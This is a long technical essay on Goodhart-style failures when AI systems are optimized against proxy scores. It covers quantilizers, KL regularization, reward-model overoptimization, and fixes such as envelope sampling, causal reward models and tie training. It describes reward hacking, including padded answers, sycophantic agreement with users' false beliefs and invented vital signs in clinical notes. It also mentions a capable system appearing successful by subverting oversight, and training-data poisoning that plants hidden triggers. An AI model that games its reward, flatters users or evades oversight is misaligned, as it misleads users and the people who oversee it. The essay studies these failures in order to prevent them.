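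The other form is a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant use wind as an example. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, which changes the link between measured speed and storm damage. The process being measured may also change. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower air would be wrong about the upper air.

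More data from the tested range can reveal model insufficiency, but not a regime change. In the length example, if readers' ratings vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 1,800 ratings for the estimated curvature to be two standard errors from zero.

*Embedded Agency* relates regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. A developer can measure and allow for noise inside the tested range, but will find it harder to anticipate a sharp change outside it.

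### A boundary in the tail

Garrabrant gave an example in which score and quality follow correlated bell curves, but only points inside a circle around the average can occur. The correlation is real, and the limit on which points are possible causes the trouble.

If the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 4 standard deviations, the circle removes only about one point in 330, and the correlation among the rest is still about 0.8. Choosing at random from the top of the ranking gives these averages.

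| Points kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 1.95 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.04 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.87 |
| Top one in a million | 1.4 |

Without the circle, the top one in a million by score would average nearly 4 in quality. With it, the highest possible score is 4, and the only point that reaches it has a quality of 0. As selection gets stronger, it first finds points that are good on both measures, then points near the circle's edge, where a higher score lowers the maximum possible quality.

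A quantilizer with q between 0.1% and 1% does well here. But a designer who tested 1,000 random points would see only about one from the top 0.1%, so they would have no evidence from the test that selecting from an even smaller top fraction lowers quality.

### What each method needs

If a share ε of the base distribution lies outside the tested range, the quantilizer's cap limits drafts from outside that range to at most ε/q of its output, however much the scorer overrates them. The designer has to trust that ε is small, but doesn't need to know anything about the scorer's mistakes.

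The quantilizer also works only if there are enough good ordinary drafts near the top. If only out-of-range drafts score well, a small q selects them and a large q gives mediocre results, so the remedy is a better scorer.

KL regularization depends on the size of the mistake as well. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple model in which the scorer rates a few bad outputs γ points above the good ones. Under KL regularization, the bad outputs make up this share of what the system produces:

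ε · exp(γ/β) / (ε · exp(γ/β) + 1 − ε).

Bad drafts make up half the output when β = γ / ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.43 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 3. Their share changes abruptly around this threshold, from 2% at β = 1 to 96% at β = 0.3. To halve the threshold, a designer needs bad drafts to be about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Nobody has tested these drafts, so γ is usually as unknown as ε.

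A random-draw satisficer needs a threshold that plenty of ordinary, tested drafts can pass. If the threshold is above every score the developers checked, the satisficer accepts only drafts whose scores nobody has verified. Setting the threshold as a percentage of the highest score found carries the same risk, because the highest score may well belong to an overrated draft.

Even a modest threshold only sets a minimum score, so a satisficer with a powerful search could still return an extreme draft. A designer could add a maximum score, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a draft unlike any of those tested can still score within the tested range.

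### Overoptimization in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the best-known measurements of this pattern. Measuring the decline with human judges would have required very many ratings, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized GPT-3-series language models against the smaller models' scores.

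They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by taking the best of n answers. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

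The coefficients a and b (α and β in the original) differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the curve. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

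They linked the two terms to two Goodhart failures. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the gold reward would also grow in proportion to d, but with a smaller slope, so they used the gap between the proxy's slope and a to measure regressional failure. They attributed b mostly to extremal failure, because optimization moves answers away from those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which they took to mean the models were more robust.

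This reading is plausible, but the curves alone can't establish it. The researchers acknowledged that less well-behaved noise could also make the gold reward fall, and heavy-tailed errors are one example. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh answers k times during optimization, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances add up, then the final gold reward under reinforcement learning rises by b · d · ln k. On the researchers' reading, retraining would then reduce the extremal part of the loss and leave the regressional part unchanged.

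At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would have. The researchers warned that this could depend on the training settings. If this holds generally, a KL penalty can keep a system from going far past the peak gold reward but can't raise that peak.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, yet reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore may not suit another. Limits carried over better between models of different sizes, since language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

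The experiment measured agreement with the gold reward model, not with people, so errors in that model, such as a preference for answers that only look correct, would not show up as a decline in the score.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

In Carey's three computer games, the maximizers left the range of human behaviour. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on a hill as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In Video Pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely. Carey's measure of true performance subtracts points for this.

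The amount of data may help explain why the 1% quantilizer beat plain imitation in Hopper but not in Mountain Car or Video Pinball. Carey had 3,835 recordings of human play for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball. The top 1% is therefore about 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not reliably raise even the proxy score. The trained quantilizers weren't optimizing the proxy effectively, so this result is weak evidence about how a true quantilizer would perform. In Hopper, quantilizers with larger values of q hardly improved on imitation.

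### When a moderate strength is best

The rise and fall of the gold reward suggests that some moderate strength of optimization is always best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proposed a model that explains why the decline should happen. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth restates the model and argues that it needs different assumptions.

In the model, a state of the world has several features, such as health and wealth, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy.

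In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of two features, x and y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. For the drafting system, x could be how polished an answer is and y how carefully the system has checked its facts, with limited time for both. Suppose the score depends only on polish.

If polish and checking both start at 3, quality is 6. The system has some time to spare, so it can raise polish to 3.58 without cutting back on checking, which brings quality to 6.58. After that, more polish means less checking. The score is highest when polish is 4.25 and checking is 0, where quality is only 4.25. Stopping when polish reached 3.58 would have kept nearly all the available gain, since the best possible quality is 6.64, with polish and checking both at 3.32.

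Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that optimization eventually does harm if the true value satisfies a condition called compactness. Roughly, the condition is that no feature can go on rising or falling forever without the state becoming unaffordable or its value dropping below any level you name. Neth has two objections:

- The theorem guarantees a loss only if some omitted feature can fall low enough. If polish and checking both start at 2, quality rises from 4 to 6 and then drops to 4.25, which is still better than the start. The loss stops there because checking can't go below 0.
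- Compactness rules out any value function with a worst possible level. Suppose you squeeze the values in the example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The same states are still better and worse, and optimization still ends in the same place, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds when some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were. In the example, the condition holds if both features start at 3, because the best quality without any checking is 4.25, but it fails if they start at 2.

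Actual Balance doesn't guarantee an initial improvement. If polish and checking both start at 3.32, the system has no spare time and is already at the best possible quality. Raising polish to 3.62 would lower checking to about 2.94 and quality to about 6.57. Any increase in the score does some harm here, so a weaker optimizer only does less harm. The theorem also covers only where optimization ends up, not how soon the decline begins.

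*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey about the goal, optimizing some proxy within that limit, with some strength of KL regularization, does better than the base policy. The base policy in the paper's model picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. The result requires that some of these policies are in fact better than others.

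The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. At zero optimization, the true reward increases at a rate of η times its expected variance across the base policies. This is the covariance test again, and the covariance is positive because the proxy includes a positive multiple of the true reward. The theorem therefore shows that a useful proxy exists, but not that moderate optimization of every proxy improves the true reward, so it doesn't conflict with Neth's result, where optimizing the proxy can be harmful from the first step.

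Marklund and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable maximizer will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information. They prove that the minimum number of bits is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, maximizing an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, and the designer wants at least 0.5. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If even a capable agent could bring about any given outcome only one time in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes.

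That isn't a prohibitive amount. The argument for catastrophe depends on much more extreme numbers, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except within known groups of equally good outcomes. Human preferences probably generalize better than this, so the minimum may be higher than real systems need.

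### Knowing when to stop

Even when a moderate amount of optimization is best, a designer has to find that amount. Neth describes a strategy called chill optimization, in which the designer optimizes a proxy until things start getting worse, then stops and looks for a better proxy. The designer only has to know whether the goal is rising or falling, which takes less information than measuring it exactly.

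Neth admits that this can also be hard to know. The harm may be delayed, or something unrelated may be causing the decline. If fewer users of the drafting system are satisfied, the answers may have become worse, or people may have started asking harder questions. A developer could also miss a decline by checking the wrong drafts.

In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, if bad outputs are truly 1 point worse than good ones, the scorer's average squared error over the base distribution is ε · (1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 3, this is only 0.016, so the scorer looks very accurate on ordinary drafts. A developer who reads 30 random drafts has about a 3% chance of seeing a bad one. But a 1% quantilizer whose top 1% includes all the bad drafts outputs a bad one 10% of the time, so a developer who reads 30 of its outputs has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. It is therefore much better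 to check the optimized system's outputs than drafts from the base distribution.

### Looking for overrated outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues develop this idea into a method called envelope sampling. The designer works out what the system would produce if optimized against the current scorer. Experts then label a sample of those outputs, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and the designer corrects the scorer before the real optimization begins. The extra weight matters when the scorer overrates some bad outputs more than others, because the most overrated ones would otherwise take up most of the sample.

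They prove how many labels this saves when each label corrects the score of only one output. Suppose 100 different bad drafts together make up 0.1% of the base distribution. If optimization is strong enough, about 1,540 labels from envelope sampling find all of them with 95% probability, whereas 71,000 labels from the base distribution would probably still miss at least 12. A real scorer would generalize from one bad draft to similar ones, so both methods should need fewer labels in practice.

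One experiment used trivia questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The language model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and initially chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The scorer rewarded agreement with the user. KL regularization with β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%, so the penalty offered little protection at that strength. (A 50% quantilizer could at most have doubled the error rate, to 6.2%.)

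The researchers then corrected the scorer on a sample of 256 labelled answers and repeated the optimization. When the answers came from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of them were correct. When they came from envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%, lower than before any optimization.

The other experiment was closer to ordinary use. A language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The scorer gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the first model had invented them. At first, only 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

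The researchers labelled eight notes and had another model use them to revise the scoring instructions. When the eight notes came from the base model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose to 0.658. The main benefit was avoiding harm, since quality improved by only 0.007 over the untrained model. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, judged quality, so any mistakes it shares with the scorer would have gone unnoticed.

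The theory behind the method also assumes that an output's true quality stays within a set distance of its score. The designer has to choose that distance, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to verify.

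## Causal failure: raising the score without raising the goal

Padding an answer can raise its score without making it better, even if longer answers in the training data were better. Statisticians write P(V | U = u) for the quality of answers observed to score u, and P(V | do(U = u)) for their quality when someone sets the score to u. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes reward hacking to confusing the two. A reward model learns what good answers look like from recorded preferences, but training then uses its score to determine what the language model writes.

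### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failure into three forms, according to where the designer intervenes.

In a shared-cause intervention, the designer changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. Suppose the developers give the drafting system a good reference library on water treatment, and its answers become longer and better. Every draft now draws on the same knowledge, so the remaining differences in length have other causes, and length becomes a weaker guide to which draft is best. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, and students' scores on two different tests then probably correlate less than before. The outcome need not be worse than without the intervention, but further selection on the score can be counterproductive.

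An intermediary is a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. For example, good answers might contain more citations because they make more claims that need support, and the scorer might give higher scores to answers with more citations. If the developers require five citations in every answer, scores rise, quality stays the same, and citations no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

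In metric manipulation, the designer sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Appending a stock phrase that raises every draft's score would be an example. (When someone else alters the metric for their own ends, the failure is adversarial.)

Causal failure can occur even when the model is accurate. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner who has an accurate model of wind speeds can still site windmills badly, because enough windmills in one area change the wind.

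### Does a quantilizer select or intervene?

Garrabrant is right that causal failure disappears under pure sampling, provided that choosing a candidate doesn't change it and the candidates come from the population in which the correlation was observed. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*'s example, choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs doesn't affect how the algorithm performs.

A quantilizer that picks from answers people have already posted on a forum meets both conditions. If longer posts there are better on average because their writers know more, the same is true of the posts it picks. Causal failure does not occur at any q, though noise and unfamiliar kinds of post can still cause other failures.

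A quantilizer that picks among its own actions may meet neither condition. Garrabrant imagined a person who avoids the doctor because hearing no bad news is a sign of good health. Suppose an AI assistant plans someone's year, and its proxy is a low number of worrying diagnoses. If 5% of the plans people ordinarily make include no medical appointments, those plans score highest. A 10% quantilizer chooses one of them half the time, and a 5% quantilizer always does. Although the quantilizer only samples plans, carrying one out intervenes on the number of diagnoses.

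The covariance test would reveal the problem if the covariance is taken over the plans the assistant can choose and the goal is measured after somebody has carried them out. Even then, records of how people fared under each plan could be misleading, because people who feel well are more likely to skip appointments. To avoid this, the designer would have to assign plans at random. Drafts are easier to test, because a careful reader can judge a text without knowing why the system wrote it.

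### Padding at different strengths

Suppose the proxy is length, and lengths follow a bell curve. In answers by human authors, length has a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness. In the drafting system's own output, extra length is padding, and each standard deviation of it lowers usefulness by 0.1 times the standard deviation of usefulness among the human answers.

| Answers kept | Average extra length (standard deviations) | Change in usefulness, human answers | Change in usefulness, system's drafts |
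|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest 50% | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| Longest 10% | 1.75 | +0.88 | −0.18 |
| Longest 1% | 2.67 | +1.33 | −0.27 |

A designer who checked the proxy on human answers would expect the values in the third column but get those in the fourth. No value of q increases usefulness, and the best choice is q = 1, a random draft. KL regularization doesn't help either, since it raises the average length by 1/β standard deviations and lowers usefulness by 0.1/β. A satisficer that draws at random until a draft is at least 2 standard deviations longer than average loses 0.24 units of usefulness. A satisficer with a powerful search could write a draft 20 standard deviations longer than average and lose 2 units, if usefulness keeps falling at the same rate.

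So a limit keeps the loss small but can't correct the direction of optimization. If the designer instead ranked the drafts from shortest to longest, the 10% quantilizer would gain 0.18 with the same q.

### Equally likely drafts

KL regularization can't correct the direction because of how it compares two drafts. Dividing its solution for draft x₁ by its solution for draft x₂ gives

π(x₁)/π(x₂) = (π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂)) · exp((U(x₁) − U(x₂))/β).

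*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states, as a proposition about image generators, that if two outputs are equally likely under the base distribution, the proxy alone determines which becomes more likely. Suppose the untuned system is as likely to write a concise answer as a padded version of it, and the padded version scores half a point more. A larger β brings the two probabilities closer, but no value of β makes the padded version less likely than the concise one, even if every reader would prefer the concise one.

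The base distribution helps only when it already favours the better draft. If the untuned system writes the padded draft a tenth as often as the concise one, then at β = 1 the tuned system still writes it about a sixth as often.

He et al. conclude that only outputs with misleading scores need a KL penalty. Their method applies it to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look most suspicious. A score looks suspicious when the image beats the rest of its batch far more often under the proxy than under two other reward models. This was enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments. In one of them, the proxy rewarded legible text in images, and ordinary training produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. The check can miss a causal failure if the other reward models share the proxy's mistake. If all of them reward length, for example, a padded answer won't look suspicious.

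### Is it just another kind of noise?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expects the two to behave alike. The padding example can test this if the score also responds to substance, as real scores do. Let the score be S + wL, where S is an answer's substance, L is its padding, and w is the weight the scorer gives to padding. Suppose S and L are independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and usefulness is S − 0.1L. Each extra point of score then goes with an expected change in usefulness of

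(1 − 0.1w) / (1 + w²).

If padding did not reduce usefulness, this factor would be 1/(1 + w²), the same as the shrinkage factor for noise with variance w². At w = 1 the factor is 0.45 for padding and 0.5 for noise, so padding shrinks the gains almost as noise would. The top 10% of drafts by score average 1.12 in usefulness, and the top 1% average 1.70. Optimizing less would reduce padding, but the user would lose more from the reduced substance than they would gain from the reduced padding.

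The comparison no longer holds when the score depends mostly on padding. The factor is negative above w = 10, so higher scores go with worse answers. The paper's formula for regressional failure can't produce a negative factor, since it implies that the goal always rises with the proxy.

The remedies also differ. More training data can make a scorer less noisy, but more preferences of the same kind won't remove the link between length and approval. Averaging several scorers won't remove it either if they all reward length.

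### Length, tone and flattery in learned rewards

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that no good AI example of causal failure came to mind, and that AI systems could easily avoid such errors. Several examples have since appeared in learned reward models.

Length is the best-known bias, but developers can't treat it in isolation. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that exploits based on length and on flattery look nearly identical in a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one also spots the other, and optimizing a system to exploit one also increases the other. Penalizing a single bias can therefore redirect the optimization toward another. Language models also often write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications, while reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Training can thus replace a hedged answer with a confident one that is no more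 likely to be right.

Fein and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. A system built on the same base model as its reward model could receive inflated scores because its phrasing is familiar to the reward model.

Flattery, or sycophancy, fits the same causal pattern. Users are often right, so agreeing with the user and being correct tend to go together. Agreeing with a user who is wrong doesn't make the answer correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization increases such agreement. Let p be the share of the untuned system's drafts that agree with a false belief. Under weak KL regularization, with β as defined earlier (theirs is its inverse), the share changes by approximately

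p(1 − p) · (average score of agreeing drafts − average score of correcting drafts) / β.

This is the covariance test with agreement in place of quality. If agreeing drafts score higher on average, flattery grows from the first step.

Agreement with a user's false belief can also grow at a very low KL divergence. Suppose a user believes that boiling removes lead, 20% of the untuned drafts agree (p = 0.2), and each of these scores half a point more than any draft that corrects the user. At β = 1, 29% of drafts agree, although the system is only 0.024 nats from its base. A limit of 0.01 nats would still let the share rise by almost 6 percentage points. For small steps, the change in behaviour is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so the first small amount of divergence has the largest effect. If the untuned system almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to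 zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, choosing the best of N answers produced more flattery on those prompts and less on the rest, where stronger optimization therefore made the system more truthful. Because the researchers told the model which side to take, the measured gaps in average score may differ from those among answers written without that instruction, but they did predict whether flattery would rise or fall.

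### Correcting the score

If a designer can identify the trait, the simplest remedy is to subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derived, but did not test, the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps flattery from rising above its base rate. In the boiling example, it is half a point, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the designer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. Optimizing against an imperfect detector would create a new proxy to exploit.

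Another approach is to score several aspects of quality separately. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) observe that when training compares a group of answers by a single score, an exploit with a higher score always gets more reinforcement than a balanced answer. Their method uses a preference model with three dimensions and rescales each to the same spread before combining them. An answer that improves on one dimension then loses to a balanced answer if its weighted losses on the other two exceed its weighted gain.

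The trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% against a reference model. Older methods that used the same kind of preference model but reduced it to a single number won 36–39%, with answers one and a half to two times as long. But online training with an ordinary single-number reward model produced a 41.9% win rate with answers only about 18% longer, so controlling length probably explains only part of the improvement. The judge was another language model, and its judgments may favor certain styles.

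#### Causal reward models

A causal reward model is designed to ignore features that don't make an answer better, without needing a list of them. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, and compute the score from the causal part alone. A separate predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make this predictor fail. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that neither ends up empty.

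In one test, the researchers planted a false cue by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both kinds. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the causal model's by 1.7. On mathematics problems, the causal model's average score hardly varied with answer length, while the other reward models gave longer answers lower scores. A language model trained against the causal model solved 74.0% of test problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained against the standard reward model. A rival method that didn't separate causal from non-causal factors reached 72.5%, so the separation may account for little of the gain.

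It isn't obvious why the design should find causes. If length reliably predicts preferences, training can improve its predictions by moving length from the non-causal part to the causal part. The planted-cue result suggests that this happens less than one might fear, but it covers only one artificial phrase. Even a reward model that found the true causes of the ratings could still reward flattery, because raters may prefer to be agreed with, in which case agreement does cause high ratings.

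#### Training on ties

Tie training changes the preference data instead. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In their simplified model, the system assigns a weight to each feature of an answer. When the differences in score are small, the weights θ that training adds satisfy

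Σθ = (2/β) · μ.

Here μ is the average difference in each feature between preferred and rejected answers, and Σ describes how those differences vary together. As before, β is the strength of the KL penalty.

Length gets a weight if preferred answers are longer on average, and this weight starts to grow at the first training step. Length can also get a weight because it correlates with substance. More data from the same source improves the estimates of μ and Σ but doesn't change their true values, so the weight remains. A stronger KL penalty divides every weight by the same number, so the system relies on length just as much relative to substance.

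A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in some irrelevant feature, such as a 200-word answer about filters and a 350-word answer with the same content. The designer labels one of them the winner at random. Any weight on length then produces confident predictions that are wrong half the time, so training reduces that weight. Ties add nothing to μ on average, because their labels are random, and they add to Σ only for the irrelevant features. If half the training pairs are ties, and their squared length differences are five times those of ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls to a sixth. The weight on substance is unchanged if the two features are uncorrelated.

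Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age correlated with quality in the training data.

| Training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
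| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate test on small neural networks, adding ties raised accuracy under a reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%, whereas accuracy had plateaued with more ordinary pairs.

Some ties help more than others. In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs and then pick the ties on which that model most strongly prefers one answer. A tie on which the model is already indifferent would teach it nothing. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ties. On a task where safe answers had contained more emojis during training, accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

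The researchers built these tasks, so they knew which features were irrelevant and could make exact ties. Producing reliable ties from ordinary preference data is still an unsolved problem, and it requires someone to judge that two answers are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter suggests correcting a model trained on quick judgments by using careful, expensive ones to find answers that tie. A respondent agrees that this would reduce reliance on features that only impress a hasty reader, but adds that it can't take the system beyond what the careful judgments capture.

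### When an irrelevant feature does no harm

A scorer can rely on an irrelevant feature without causing any loss. In the hotel experiment, as long as the correlation held, the model trained on ordinary pairs was about as accurate as the one trained with ties. Moya and colleagues show that the weight on such a feature matters only when the feature's average difference between better and worse answers changes after training. Even then, the change can be in a harmless direction.

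Length may also matter more to usefulness than the padding example assumes. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that scores correlate with length partly because the additional text can carry real information. If the drafting system writes more when it has found more to report, and usefulness rises by 0.1 units per standard deviation of length, then keeping the longest 10% of drafts raises average usefulness by 0.18 units. A developer who removed all effect of length from the score would lose that gain.

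Optimization can itself make it harmful for a scorer to favor length. Ranking finished drafts does not change them, so length still indicates how much the system found. But training the system on the same score rewards it for writing more whether or not it found anything. A scorer that is safe for choosing among drafts may therefore be unsafe for training.

The correlation can also hold throughout training and fail later. The Effective Altruism Forum version of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* uses apparent success as an example. During training, the best way to appear successful is usually to act well, but a more capable system with more freedom might appear successful by subverting oversight. If such actions are rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer can keep them rare. It doesn't protect against padding in this way, because the untuned system already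 writes padding routinely.

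## Adversarial failure: other agents who game the score

A filter manufacturer that wants the drafting system to recommend its product has a strong reason to find out what the score rewards and supply it, whereas nobody plants padding in training data to sell something. How hard the manufacturer tries depends partly on how the system selects, so limiting optimization can change which options are available as well as which one the system chooses.

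### How little an outsider has to do

Manheim and Garrabrant name their main model after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it. In the model, an agent with goal W selects on W · X before the designer selects on U. They remark that even weak selection by the agent can hijack the designer's selection.

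Suppose V, W and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where W measures how favourable a draft is to the manufacturer and X is the scoring error. The manufacturer manages only to remove the half of the drafts in which W and X have opposite signs, which are those that favour its filters but get underrated and those that disfavour them but get overrated. The average of W is still zero, so the manufacturer has gained nothing yet. But W now averages 0.80 among drafts with a positive scoring error and −0.80 among those with a negative one.

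The designer's quantilizer does the rest. Because quality and error have the same spread here, the chance that a draft's error is positive equals its percentile in the ranking. In the top fraction q, that chance averages 1 − q/2, so the average of W is

0.80 · (1 − q).

A 1% quantilizer gives the manufacturer 0.79, a 10% quantilizer 0.72, and even a 50% quantilizer 0.40. Moving from 1% to 10% reduces the user's gain in quality by a third (from 1.88 to 1.24, as with ordinary noise) and the manufacturer's gain by less than a tenth. Mild selection by the designer is therefore poor protection once the agent has tied its goal to the scoring error.

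In this version the user gets answers as good as before, because the manufacturer hasn't changed the distribution of V or X. That stops being true if the manufacturer selects harder, keeping only the tenth of drafts with the highest W · X. The variance of the scoring error then rises from 1 to about 2.3, and on a straight-line fit, an extra point of score goes with 0.30 points of quality instead of 0.5.

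### Cobra effects

The designer can also create the problem by rewarding high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the reward changes the agent's goal from W to W + U.

In the normal cobra effect, the agent raises the score by changing something else, which the designer had not observed or which had never varied. Suppose the developers pay freelancers to write sample answers and base the pay on each answer's score. A freelancer who discovers that answers score higher when they end with a table will add one to every answer.

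In the non-causal version, the agent only selects. A freelancer might write a hundred answers and submit the one that scores highest. If every freelancer does this, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of submissions is picking from about the top 0.1% of what they wrote. The developers set an optimization strength of 10 but get about 1,000, with whatever noise and extremal failure that brings.

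### A contaminated base distribution

The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds when outsiders add options, but the cap is now a multiple of the harm in the new base distribution, while the designer measured the harm in the old one.

Suppose gamed drafts always score highest and make up 1% of the base distribution. A 10% quantilizer then picks a gamed draft 10% of the time, and a 1% quantilizer always picks one. If the share of gamed drafts rises to 10%, the 10% quantilizer always picks one too.

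| Rule | Gamed drafts shown, 1% of base gamed | Gamed drafts shown, 10% of base gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 1% | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2% | 20% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| KL regularization, gamed drafts score 3β above the rest | 17% | 69% |
| Satisficer, random draw, 10% of honest drafts pass | 9% | 53% |

Gaming harms the satisficer less than the 10% quantilizer because the satisficer's threshold is fixed. Gamed drafts that pass the threshold don't displace the honest ones that pass, whereas in the quantilizer they push honest drafts out of the top 10%.

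The harm an option does can also change, but the cap is based on the assumption that it can't. A manufacturer that knows the system recommends its filter can switch to a cheaper cartridge. Following the draft then does more harm, even though its wording hasn't changed.

Testing in advance may not reveal this manipulation because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, adversaries won't want to start until the testing is over. If a designer finds one bad draft in 10,000 before launch, that rate only shows how common bad drafts are when nobody has a reason to write them.

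#### Poisoned training data

An outsider can also influence the base distribution through the model's training data. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists several ways to do this, such as manufacturing false evidence, filtering true evidence, and creating many fake identities so that a victim learns from unrepresentative examples. Researchers have since shown that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to give a language model a hidden trigger.

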